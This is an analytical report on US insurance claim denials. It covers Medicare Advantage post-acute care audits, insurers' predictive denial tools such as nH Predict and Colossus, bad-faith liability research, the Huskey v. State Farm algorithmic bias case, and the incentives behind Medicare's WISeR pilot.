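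After a hospital stay, a nursing home resident may need daily skilled care for a few weeks, which Medicare covers. The companies refused 40% of requests for this care for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought residents could return to their usual home and have occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy, while others suggested that some residents were too impaired to take part in daily therapy. Either could be true of a particular patient, but refusing daily skilled care is also likely to cost the plan less.

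### What a reversed denial can show

Of 100 nursing denials, patients appealed 18, and the insurers reversed about 17 and upheld one. If every reversal corrected a mistake and the upheld denial was right, at least 17 of the 100 were wrong. Patients did not appeal the other 82, so any of those could also have been wrong, and the total could be as high as 99. The same reasoning gives a range of 13% to 82% for rehabilitation and 13% to 77% for long-term hospitals.

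Even the lower limits are valid only if every reversal corrected an error, which insurers dispute. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the trade association AHIP said that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has sent information missing from the original request. It also objected that HHS OIG had not separated paperwork denials from medical ones.

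This objection is fair if the overturn rate is read as a measure of bad medical judgement, but weaker if the question is whether patients went without care they were owed. A woman whose therapy notes arrived late may have qualified for the nursing stay all along. The reviewer could not have known this from her file, however carefully they read it, but a call to the hospital might have helped her.

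KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their star ratings, the quality scores Medicare gives plans. Upholding a denial and then losing before the independent reviewer hurts a plan's rating, so an insurer may prefer to pay for a stay it still considers unnecessary.

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing denials that patients appealed. This figure probably reflects how the company handles appeals more than how many of its denials were wrong, since an insurer that automatically paid everyone who appealed would reach 100% regardless of its first decisions. That does little to excuse the company, because if nearly every appeal succeeds, whether a refused patient gets her nursing stay depends mostly on whether somebody appeals for her. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that older people with cognitive decline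 may be especially badly placed to appeal.

The 18 companies other than UnitedHealth must have reversed about 92% of their appealed denials for the overall rate to reach 95%. Healthcare Dive nevertheless attributed the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals.

Yaver wants insurers to give a reason for every reversal, so that regulators can distinguish a bad decision from a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition. This would make the lower limit of 17% more reliable, but reducing the upper limit would require reading the files of patients who never appealed.

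### The audit that reopened the files

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), HHS OIG auditors randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They excluded three that did not belong in the study. Coding experts compared each of the rest with the coverage rules the insurer had cited, and a physician read the patient's records if the question was medical.

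The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That is about 1,600 of the week's 12,273 denials, or 85,000 a year at the same pace.

The audit method slightly favored the insurers. One physician could confirm that a denial was right, but a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted the care as medically necessary. The insurers also supplied the records, and the auditors could not check whether anything was missing.

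Many of the errors came from insurers' own clinical criteria. One company refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, though Medicare's rule had no such restriction. Another denied nursing facility care to a patient who had bedsores and a skin infection and could stand for only a few minutes. It offered home visits instead, but reversed the denial on appeal.

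Some insurers blamed missing documents for denials when the records already in the file were enough. This weakens AHIP's explanation, though the auditors did not estimate how common the problem was.

Some of the 13% of denials may have complied with the rules in force in 2019. CMS, which runs Medicare, let insurers add criteria that didn't contradict its own, and HHS OIG could not always tell which ones CMS would accept. Since January 2024, CMS has allowed insurers to use internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, so the same denials would be harder to justify today.

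The auditors also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% of the denied requests should have been paid. Most of the errors in this part of the sample came from staff overlooking something or from faulty programming. A programming error, unlike a reviewer's oversight, repeats until somebody notices it. One insurer's system failed to send certain physical therapy claims to a person for checking, and the company said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

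Only 2.8% of the prior authorization denials were both false under Medicare's rules and reversed within three months, which means insurers corrected about one in five of their false denials. In the sample, they reversed every false denial that a patient or provider had appealed, so the appeals process failed mainly because people did not use it. A one-in-five chance of correction implies a damages multiplier of about 4.8, fairly close to the 5.8 in the earlier nursing example. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%.

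The 13% is not a reliable estimate for nursing denials in 2024, because the sample covered all kinds of care and post-acute stays were prominent among the errors. If insurers had again corrected only one in five wrongful nursing denials in 2024, the 17 reversals would imply that about 81 of every 100 denials were wrong. If they had corrected half, the number would be 34. LeadingAge reports that HHS OIG now plans to review a sample of post-acute case files in depth. The 2022 sample of 247 produced an interval about ten percentage points wide, so even a few hundred nursing files could replace the range of 17% to 99% with a useful estimate.

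### The savings in the insurers' own documents

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined insurers' reasons for denials rather than individual patients. The subcommittee's majority staff, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions across its business had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 per denial. Automatically approving up to 174,000 admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. These per-case amounts are close to the $10,000 claim and $50 review in the earlier worked example, and they help explain why CVS dropped a plan to require fewer prior authorizations. According to a March 2022 agenda, the lost savings were "too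 large to move forward."

In 2019, CVS also tested a model that estimated how likely an inpatient request was to be approved, so that the company could approve the most likely ones without review. CVS calculated that, at a setting meant to maximise savings, 1.5% of Medicare Advantage requests were "mistakes" and the model saved a net $3.6 million. At a setting meant to maximise approvals, the mistake rate was 2.1% and the model lost more than $400,000.

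A mistake here meant an automatic approval of a request that CVS staff thought the company should deny. The approval counted as a mistake, and its cost as a loss, even if the staff were wrong and the patient was entitled to the care.

The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute care, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. CVS staff later suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% for Medicare Advantage as a whole. The remaining requests would go to human reviewers rather than be denied automatically, but CVS set the threshold for review by weighing staff time against the cost of false approvals. The company did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities.

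UnitedHealthcare's documents describe a tool that affected denials more directly. In early 2021, the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for its reviewers. Committee minutes recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The Senate staff acknowledged that humans still made the denials.

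If that evidence was sound, the tool was catching false approvals. But a tool that was better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve would also produce more denials, and the Senate staff describe no test of whether the tool missed evidence in the patient's favour.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag post-acute cases that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid the appeal, which could simply mean asking hospitals for better records at the start. The Senate staff worried that the company would correct the errors patients were likely to contest and ignore the others. CVS also planned a model to predict the volume of appeals but never implemented it.

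### Denial rates before and after automation

The Senate staff also obtained denial rates by type of facility, which insurers do not have to publish. The table shows some of them alongside the June 2024 rates from HHS OIG's investigation.

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 66% |
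| UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana, rehabilitation | 55.4% | 51.3% | 54% |
| Humana, long-term hospital | 57.3% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS, rehabilitation | 39.3% | 48.1% | 51% |
| CVS, long-term hospital | 61.7% | 72.5% | 80% |

UnitedHealthcare's nursing denials rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to 34,000 in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. During this period, the company was introducing automation and, from 2021, transferring the management of post-acute care to its sister company naviHealth.

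The timing is suggestive but also fits other explanations. UnitedHealthcare's nursing denial rate had already almost tripled, to 4.1%, in 2020, before the 2021 transfer, although naviHealth had worked for the insurer since July 2019. Denials also rose steeply for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. Humana, a naviHealth client since 2017, had a lower nursing denial rate in 2022 (6.3%) than in 2019 (7.1%).

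The pandemic further complicates the comparison, because Humana relaxed some of its requirements and 2020 was an unusually lenient year. The Senate staff emphasise that Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these stays. Measured from 2019, the rise was only four percentage points. The staff had no evidence of how far Humana used predictive software for denials, so people may have become stricter without it.

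A denial rate can rise because more claims are wrongly denied or because fewer are wrongly approved. Investigators could separate these explanations by comparing similar patients in regions that switched to naviHealth at different times and having physicians review a sample of denials from each region.

In July 2026, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) that the disproportionate effect on post-acute care had, "if anything, intensified." The table supports this claim for Humana and CVS. At UnitedHealthcare, the nursing rate hardly changed and the other two rates fell, though comparing a single month with a full year is unreliable.

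### Why 97% is not nH Predict's error rate

naviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests in June 2024. HHS OIG found that it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. LeadingAge took this to mean that contractors' algorithms "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency."

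Like the 90% error rate alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the 97% figure excludes denials that nobody appealed. It also concerns a different decision from the one in the lawsuit, because the auditors counted requests for admission. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those requests in May 2023, about a year before the month in the audit. LeadingAge says that naviHealth uses an algorithm for both admissions and length of stay. HHS OIG's figures cannot settle that disagreement.

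The Senate staff found a presentation from January 2022 in which a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the document was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions. Even if the presentation was accurate, it describes the process as it was more than a year before the company says the practice ended.

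naviHealth was also stricter than others about rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, as Healthcare Dive noted. If UnitedHealth is right that it doesn't use nH Predict for those settings, something else must account for the difference there, perhaps training, internal criteria or the mix of patients. The same thing could account for the gap in nursing denials. HHS OIG itself questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

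For nH Predict, the more relevant decision is when to end a stay that has already begun. LeadingAge says nursing facilities must submit two to four further requests during a typical stay, and the 2026 reports do not cover them. The Senate staff describe one patient from 2019 for whom naviHealth's tool projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. This timing would be expected if the company used the prediction as a limit, but it could also be a coincidence, since this is a single case chosen by a lawyer.

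Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare to provide much better evidence by July 28, 2026. They requested the number of notices ending nursing coverage each year since 2023, the average stay before a notice, the results of appeals, and how soon patients who won their appeals received another notice. These records could show whether notices clustered around the predicted end dates if they were combined with the predicted length of each stay.

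### The evidence for stricter review

The insurers' best argument is that traditional Medicare, which rarely uses prior authorization, has paid for a lot of unnecessary care. AHIP cited HHS OIG's own estimate that Medicare spent $5.7 billion in 2013 on inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. If many rehabilitation requests are invalid, a high denial rate does not by itself show wrongdoing. Insurers also upheld 57% of the rehabilitation denials that were appealed, which fits this view, although they were judging their own decisions.

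The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledged studies, including one of hip fracture patients, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and had equal or better outcomes. Most of that research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose. Average outcomes can also be good even if the minority of patients who needed a facility and could not get in were seriously harmed.

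The insurers also say the figures are out of date. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the Medicare Advantage industry, told Fierce Healthcare that plans had eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That could be progress, but these figures don't show whether any of the eliminated authorizations were for post-acute care. KFF points out that without data for each service, nobody can tell whether the insurers' promises have made a difference.

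### The data Medicare does not yet collect

CMS audits insurers every year and can fine them. Its auditors review a sample of denials but, according to HHS OIG, do not calculate what share were inappropriate. In 2015, CMS cited 56% of the contracts it audited for clinically inappropriate denials. Because that figure is the share of contracts with a violation, each cited insurer could have made a few wrong denials or thousands. In 2024, CMS added narrower audits of compliance with its new coverage rules, in which physicians reviewed denied requests. CMS expected that year's audits to reach plans with about 88% of members, but the Senate staff doubted that they would catch enough wrongful denials to deter insurers.

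CMS requires insurers to report how many requests they deny in total, but not how many they deny for each type of service. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing requests could therefore rise ninefold while its reported overall rate stayed almost flat. HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. HHS OIG lists the recommendation as open and unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

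According to KFF, CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data by plan and service. It expects to require reporting from 2027, though the results will take several years to appear.

Data on services and contractors would show where denials are unusually frequent, but not whether software influenced them. When CMS wrote its rules on electronic prior authorization, commenters asked it to require insurers to report which software or AI tools they used and who took part in each decision. CMS declined, saying the benefit did not justify the extra work for insurers.

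## Car and home insurance, where wrongful denials can bring damages beyond the claim

Members of Medicare Advantage and employer plans can rarely win much more in court than the benefit their plan refused. Car and home insurers face heavier penalties in most states, because their policyholders can also sue for bad faith. States began allowing these suits at different times, which let economists test whether liability changes how insurers settle claims. Insurers pay more in states that allow these suits, but it is harder to tell whether the extra money goes to people with valid claims.

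### The duty and the "fairly debatable" defence

Until the twentieth century, a policyholder who sued over an unpaid claim could recover only the amount due under the policy, even if the insurer had refused deliberately. *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability* (Tennyson and Warfel, 2008), a paper published by an insurers' trade association, traces the change to a 1973 California case, *Gruenberg v. Aetna*. Fire had destroyed a man's business, and the insurer's representative told the fire investigator that the owner had too much insurance. Prosecutors charged the owner with arson, but a court dismissed the case for lack of probable cause. The insurer still refused to pay because he had put off an interview under oath with the insurer while he faced the charges.

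The California Supreme Court held that an insurer must not unreasonably withhold payment, and that a policyholder can sue over a breach of this duty in tort, which is a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. Tort damages cover all the harm the refusal caused, such as lost earnings and distress, and can include punitive damages for especially bad conduct. This kind of claim is called first-party bad faith because the claimant is the insurer's own customer.

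In 1978, Wisconsin's highest court adopted a narrower rule in *Anderson v. Continental*. An insurer may contest a claim that is "fairly debatable", as long as it investigates properly and evaluates the results reasonably. If it does both and is still wrong, it owes the benefit but no bad-faith damages. The table shows how widely the rules varied in 2008.

| State | What the policyholder must show | What she can recover |
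|---|---|---|
| California | The insurer withheld payment unreasonably | All harm, and punitive damages for egregious conduct |
| Wisconsin | The insurer had no reasonable basis, and knew this or recklessly ignored it | All harm, and punitive damages for malice or outrageous conduct |
| Arkansas | Malicious, dishonest or oppressive conduct | All harm, and punitive damages |
| Utah | Breach of the contract's duty of good faith | Foreseeable losses, but no punitive damages without a separate tort such as fraud |
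| Colorado (2008 statute) | Unreasonable denial | Twice the benefit, plus legal costs |
| Washington (2007 statute) | Unreasonable denial, or certain unfair practices | Up to three times the actual damages, plus legal fees |

By the earlier multiplier formula, doubling the benefit removes an insurer's gain only if the insurer ends up paying after at least half of its false denials. Tripling it works if the insurer pays after at least a third. Florida's statute also required policyholders to give 60 days' notice before suing, and an insurer could avoid the suit by paying or correcting the problem in that time, according to a 2012 Florida Senate analysis. An insurer could therefore refuse valid claims and pay only the people who sent a notice.

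The "fairly debatable" defence can matter more than the size of the damages. In the earlier example, denying a $10,000 claim saved the insurer $8,200 before any liability. Suppose courts treat a claim as debatable unless it has at least an 80% chance of being valid. If bad-faith damages average more than $10,250 per false denial, the insurer will pay every claim that meets that standard. But it will still gain by denying a claim with a 79% chance, however large the damages are. Without the defence, an average liability of $41,000 would lead it to deny only claims with less than a 20% chance. Real courts are less predictable than this, so a cautious insurer will also pay some claims below 80%.

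### Can a model's score justify a denial?

Under the Wisconsin test, a score seems a poor substitute for an investigation. A fraud model might give a burglary claim a 70% chance of being false because the policy is new and the claimant has debts. If the insurer refuses the claim on that basis alone, it is relying on how similar claims turned out and has learned nothing about this burglary. If the score instead leads the insurer to send an investigator who finds forged receipts, the receipts justify the refusal, not the score.

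An insurer could reply that a well-tested model is more consistent than its adjusters. If 95% of past claims with the same score had proved fraudulent, a court might accept that the new claim was at least debatable. That figure would have to come from investigations of those claims, rather than from the insurer's own refusals to pay them.

A model can also be evidence against the insurer. Lawyers at Cohen Ziffer argue in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* that software designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim, and that policyholders should ask for its training data. Under *Anderson*, one way to justify punitive damages is to prove a deliberate company-wide practice of underpaying. A software setting applies to every claim the software handles, so a record of who chose the setting and why could prove such a practice.

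States that require knowledge or recklessness may discourage insurers from testing their models. An insurer that audits its model and finds that a fifth of the recommended denials are wrong can no longer say it didn't know. An insurer that never checks has a stronger defense, unless the court considers the failure to check reckless. California's rule discourages testing less because liability depends only on whether the insurer acted reasonably.

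### What happened to settlements

The main studies use the Insurance Research Council's surveys of closed car insurance claims. The Council is an industry research body. The studies focus on uninsured motorist cover, which pays a driver's injury costs when the driver at fault has no insurance. Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004), in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, compared claims from more than 60 insurers in the 1992 survey. Fifteen of the states did not recognise bad-faith claims. They found that payments were higher in the states that did, after controlling for injury severity, other legal reforms and whether the claimant had a lawyer.

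The increase was larger for people without lawyers, which surprised the researchers. Insurers may have changed how they treated everyone, or lawyers may already have been getting more for their clients. Either way, the result is encouraging for people who would never sue. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, appeals help only the patients who file them.

Tennyson and Warfel analysed nearly 6,000 claims from the 1997 survey. With similar controls, payments were 12.4% higher in states that treated bad faith as a tort, though the amounts claimed did not differ significantly. They also compared how insurers investigated claims and how many paid claims had features that investigators associate with fraud.

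| Share of paid claims | Tort states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer asked for an independent medical exam | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Insurer had a professional review the treatment and bills | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Police report from the scene | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| No visible injury at the scene | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Sprain or strain was the worst injury | 69.1% | 60.7% |

Tennyson and Warfel concluded that fear of liability made insurers less willing to challenge doubtful claims. Their best evidence is the gap in medical exams, because it is large and insurers decide whether to request an exam. The other differences are weaker signs of fraud, since most reported sprains are real and police attend accidents more often in some places than in others. Apart from checking claims of similar size, the comparison doesn't adjust for such differences between states.

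*Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) used a stronger design. It covered accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997, a period when courts in 27 states followed California in adopting the tort. Because states changed their rules in different years, the study could compare changes in settlements after a state adopted the tort with changes elsewhere. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between states, such as how often police attend accidents. After adoption, settlements rose and insurers became less likely to underpay, with little sign that the effect faded.

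The fall in underpayment is the best evidence that liability protects people with valid claims, but it is imperfect. The surveys record what drivers claimed and received, and nobody reviewed the files to determine what the insurer owed. Liability probably reduced both underpayment and the scrutiny of weak claims, but these studies cannot establish how much it reduced each.

The surveys also leave out claims that closed without a payment, so they can show whether insurers paid too little, a partial false denial, but not whether insurers refused fewer valid claims outright. They end in 1997, when adjusters made most of these decisions with little software. The same fear of liability could affect the managers who set a model's threshold, but no one has tested that with these data.

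Tennyson and Warfel expected policyholders to bear the cost through higher premiums, but they measured payments rather than premiums. If an insurer spends 70 cents of each premium dollar on claims, a 12.4% rise in payments would add about 9% to the price of uninsured motorist cover. Part of that increase would pay for fraud and part for injuries that insurers used to undervalue.

New liability also led to more trials at first. In *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, Asmat and Tennyson (2016) found that 33% of lawsuits in tort states went to trial in the 1977 survey, but less than 3% did in 1997. After adjusting for differences between claims, they estimated that in the first states to adopt the tort, the chance of a trial rose by more than 20% relative to other states, but ended more than 10% below the chance in those states. They attribute the pattern to uncertainty about the rules,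 which fell as courts clarified them. The sample contained only 467 lawsuits, so the exact figures are less reliable than the trend. New liability rules for AI might cause a similar temporary rise in trials.

### How Colossus valued injuries

Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, began using Colossus, a program that values injury claims, in 1995 and 1996. An insurer that pays $7,500 on a claim worth $10,000 has wrongly denied $2,500, and the claimant may never find out.

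The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes an agreement between Allstate and state regulators that describes how adjusters use the Colossus software to value injury claims. An adjuster enters the injury, treatment and prognosis. Colossus applies about 10,000 rules to give the injury a severity score, then uses a curve to convert the score into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for harms that don't come with a bill, such as pain. It adds the medical costs and lost wages that the adjuster enters and reduces the total by the claimant's share of the blame. An experienced employee then sets a settlement range, and the adjuster negotiates within it.

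Allstate periodically "tuned" the curve to recent settlements in each of 119 regions. Its choice of settlements could lower future offers. Suppose ten people had equally severe injuries, and eight settled for $9,000 and two for $20,000. The average is $11,200. If staff remove the two large settlements as unusual, the average drops to $9,000, and the next claimant gets an offer about 20% lower.

Tuning could also lower offers without any biased selection. Suppose adjusters bargain claimants down to 3% below the software's value on average. Tuning then lowers the software's values by 3%, and adjusters bargain down another 3% from there. After ten rounds, offers would be 26% lower, before inflation. If adjusters instead paid 3% above the software's value each time, offers would rise by 34%. Allstate had completed at least ten rounds in every region by 2010, but there is no finding that offers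 fell or rose in this way.

### What regulators found and what Allstate agreed to

Claims Advisor reported that regulators investigated after what Steve Nachman, a New York official, called a "cottage industry" of lawsuits and accusations that Allstate misused Colossus to lower or deny claims. Nachman told National Underwriter (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators". Over 18 months, examiners from four lead states reviewed more than a million pages, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees, and analysed data on nearly two million injury claims.

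The examiners found no "institutional issues" of underpayment and no evidence of improper tuning. But they found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims and called for closer management oversight, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay $10M to states in claims handling settlement*. Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims and settled over 90% of those within the range its employees had set. The examiners saw no evidence of a rule that required adjusters to use the software's value.

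The examiners had planned to review individual claim files if necessary, but the lead regulators decided against it. The agreement therefore makes no finding on whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly. This is a serious gap, because underpayment that affects every claim would not show up in settlement data.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Forty-five states joined the agreement, Insurance Journal (2010) reported. The money went to the states, mainly to train examiners to monitor claims software, and claimants received none of it. The payment came to about $5 for each claim in the data.

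The other terms changed how Allstate could use the program:

- Staff could remove an unusual settlement from the tuning data only if something Colossus does not consider had significantly affected the payment. Head office had to recheck at least 10% of the removals.
- Tuning had to aim for total payments equal to the software's total recommendations, with no more than half of settlements above the recommended value.
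- Allstate could not reward employees for settling above or below the software's value, or require them to settle on that value alone.
- Allstate had to tell injury claimants that its staff might use Colossus.

The tuning target makes the software match what Allstate already pays. If Allstate underpaid every claim by 20%, Colossus would meet the target perfectly by recommending the same low amounts. The ban on rewards addresses more direct pressure, such as naviHealth's reported target for nursing stays.

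The notice to claimants described the recommendation as "only one factor among many" that adjusters consider. It did not have to state the recommended amount, so a claimant might learn that the software existed but be unable to check its result or compare it with the offer. The duty to send the notice ended when the agreement expired at the end of 2015.

### Fraud screening and *Huskey v. State Farm*

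A fraud-screening model usually selects claims for extra scrutiny, which can harm honest claimants even if the insurer eventually pays them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 home claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 40 fraudulent claims and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the people who face extra questions are honest. If the model flags 15% of honest claims in one neighbourhood and 10% in another, honest claimants in the first are 1.5 times as likely to face delay.

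In 2021, hail damaged the roof of Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois. By her account, which Courthouse News reported, State Farm took two months to send adjusters and four to approve the interior repairs. It still had not approved work on the roof when she sued in December 2022, and leaks had damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, a proposed class action, she alleges that State Farm's algorithms sort claims by likely fraud and complexity, using data that stand in for race, such as location, voice and past claims.

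The complaint's statistics come from a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. White homeowners were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month, and Black homeowners were 39% more likely to have to send extra paperwork, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. With only 151 Black respondents, percentages for Black customers could easily be off by eight points. Customers' accounts of their experiences also cannot show whether an algorithm, an adjuster or a difference in the type of damage caused the gaps.

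Leaving race out of the data wouldn't rule out racial bias. The computer scientist Mark Dredze explained in Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025) that an algorithm can infer race from other information, such as where people live and what they buy.

In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two claims under the Fair Housing Act but let a third proceed. The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be unlawful because it harms one racial group more than others, even without intent. Kendall wrote that they "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms*, 2023). She has not found that the policy caused them.

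The parties then argued over which tools State Farm had to disclose. State Farm wanted to limit the first phase of discovery to machine learning and AI, but Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani thought this might miss some relevant tools. His February 2024 order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, required discovery on any algorithmic tool that separates potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. He rejected the plaintiffs' broader request and left claims data for the whole class to a second phase.

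Harjani noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". The plaintiffs later subpoenaed seven other companies, including software suppliers, but the court paused the subpoenas while it considered State Farm's objections. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery. As of February 2026, discovery was continuing, and the court had neither certified a class nor ruled on whether State Farm discriminated.

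Two Black homeowners in Alabama made similar allegations in 2025, according to *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025).

### Getting the evidence in bad-faith suits

Policyholders have had more success obtaining claims manuals and other internal records. In August 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court required State Farm to produce claims-handling material that the company considers trade secrets, subject to court review (Rabb, 2026, *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*). The ruling concerns claims procedures generally, but insurers are likely to make the same trade-secret argument about an AI model's settings.

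An Oklahoma judge ordered State Farm to hand over internal records in a suit over hail damage. The homeowners say State Farm's process lets it avoid paying for full roof replacements. Part of the dispute concerns 360Value, a program that helps set coverage limits and estimate repair costs, according to Trellis' *Oklahoma Judge Orders State Farm to Turn Over Internal Records*. The order does not decide whether relying on software is reasonable.

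Small underpayments are difficult to challenge even with evidence. In April 2026, a federal appeals court voted 10–7 to undo a class action for the owners of 90,000 used vehicles, who said State Farm had undervalued their written-off cars. The court held that the insurer had a right to show it had paid individual owners a fair price, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). If a formula takes $500 off each payment, few owners will sue alone, and a group may have to argue over the value of every car. Class actions can still succeed, however. State Farm lost two in Seattle over payments for written-off vehicles, according to Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses*.

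Large potential damages also give insurers a reason to settle before the evidence becomes public. NPR's *Lawsuits accuse State Farm of secretly working to cut insurance payouts* (2026) reviewed nearly two dozen hail suits and found that some had ended in multimillion-dollar settlements with confidentiality agreements. In December 2026, State Farm settled more than 900 Oklahoma suits over roof damage, in which its chief executive had been facing a compelled deposition (Hand, 2026, *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*). The state attorney general's suit continues and may now be the best chance of a public ruling on how State Farm handled those claims.

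## Medicare's pilot that pays technology firms for spending avoided

In traditional Medicare, the government pays providers for each service and has rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in which technology companies review selected services and earn a share of the spending their denials prevent. If a provider or patient gets a denial overturned, the company can lose its fee. Medicare already had a similar rule for the auditors who look for overpayments, but the rule had little effect when appeals were rare or slow.

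### Two routes to a decision

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lists one company for each of the pilot's six states: Arizona (Zyter), New Jersey (Genzeon), Ohio (Innovaccer), Oklahoma (Humata Health), Texas (Cohere Health) and Washington (Virtix Health). The pilot started with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*, the pilot applies only to care in hospital outpatient departments, surgery centres, doctors' offices and homes, and Medicare's coverage rules stay the same.

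A provider can ask for prior authorization. The company checks the request against Medicare's criteria, using software and its own clinicians, and should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. A clinician must review the request before the company denies it on medical grounds. After a denial, the provider can resubmit any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

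The other route is to treat the patient first and then send the bill. Medicare's regional contractor holds the claim, and the company asks for the medical records, which the provider has 45 days to send. The company then decides whether Medicare should pay. The patient doesn't have to wait, but the provider may not be paid for the work.

Medicare's formal appeals apply only to denied claims, so after a denied request, the provider has to deliver the care, bill for it and have Medicare refuse the claim before anyone can appeal. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no claim to appeal.

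### How the companies earn their fee

For each denied request that qualifies, CMS pays

fee = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m.

B is the average amount Medicare recently paid for a visit or procedure involving that service in the state, adjusted to current local prices. When the company denies a claim after treatment, B is instead the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps companies from being paid for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier, m, is 1 for a company with a good score, 0.95 for a middling one and 0.9 for a poor one.

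Suppose B is $10,000, d is 10% and the company has a good quality score. Its fee is then $2,250, an effective share of 22.5%. Suppose also that each review costs the company $50. CMS pays nothing for approvals.

| Company's decision | What happens next | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the request | The patient gets the care | −$50 |
| Correctly denies it | The provider drops the request | +$2,200 |
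| Wrongly denies it | Nobody contests the denial | +$2,200 |
| Wrongly denies it | The provider resubmits within 120 days and the company approves | −$100 |
| Wrongly denies it | The provider treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | −$50, after returning any fee |
| Wrongly denies it | The provider sends a new request after 120 days and the company approves | +$2,150 |

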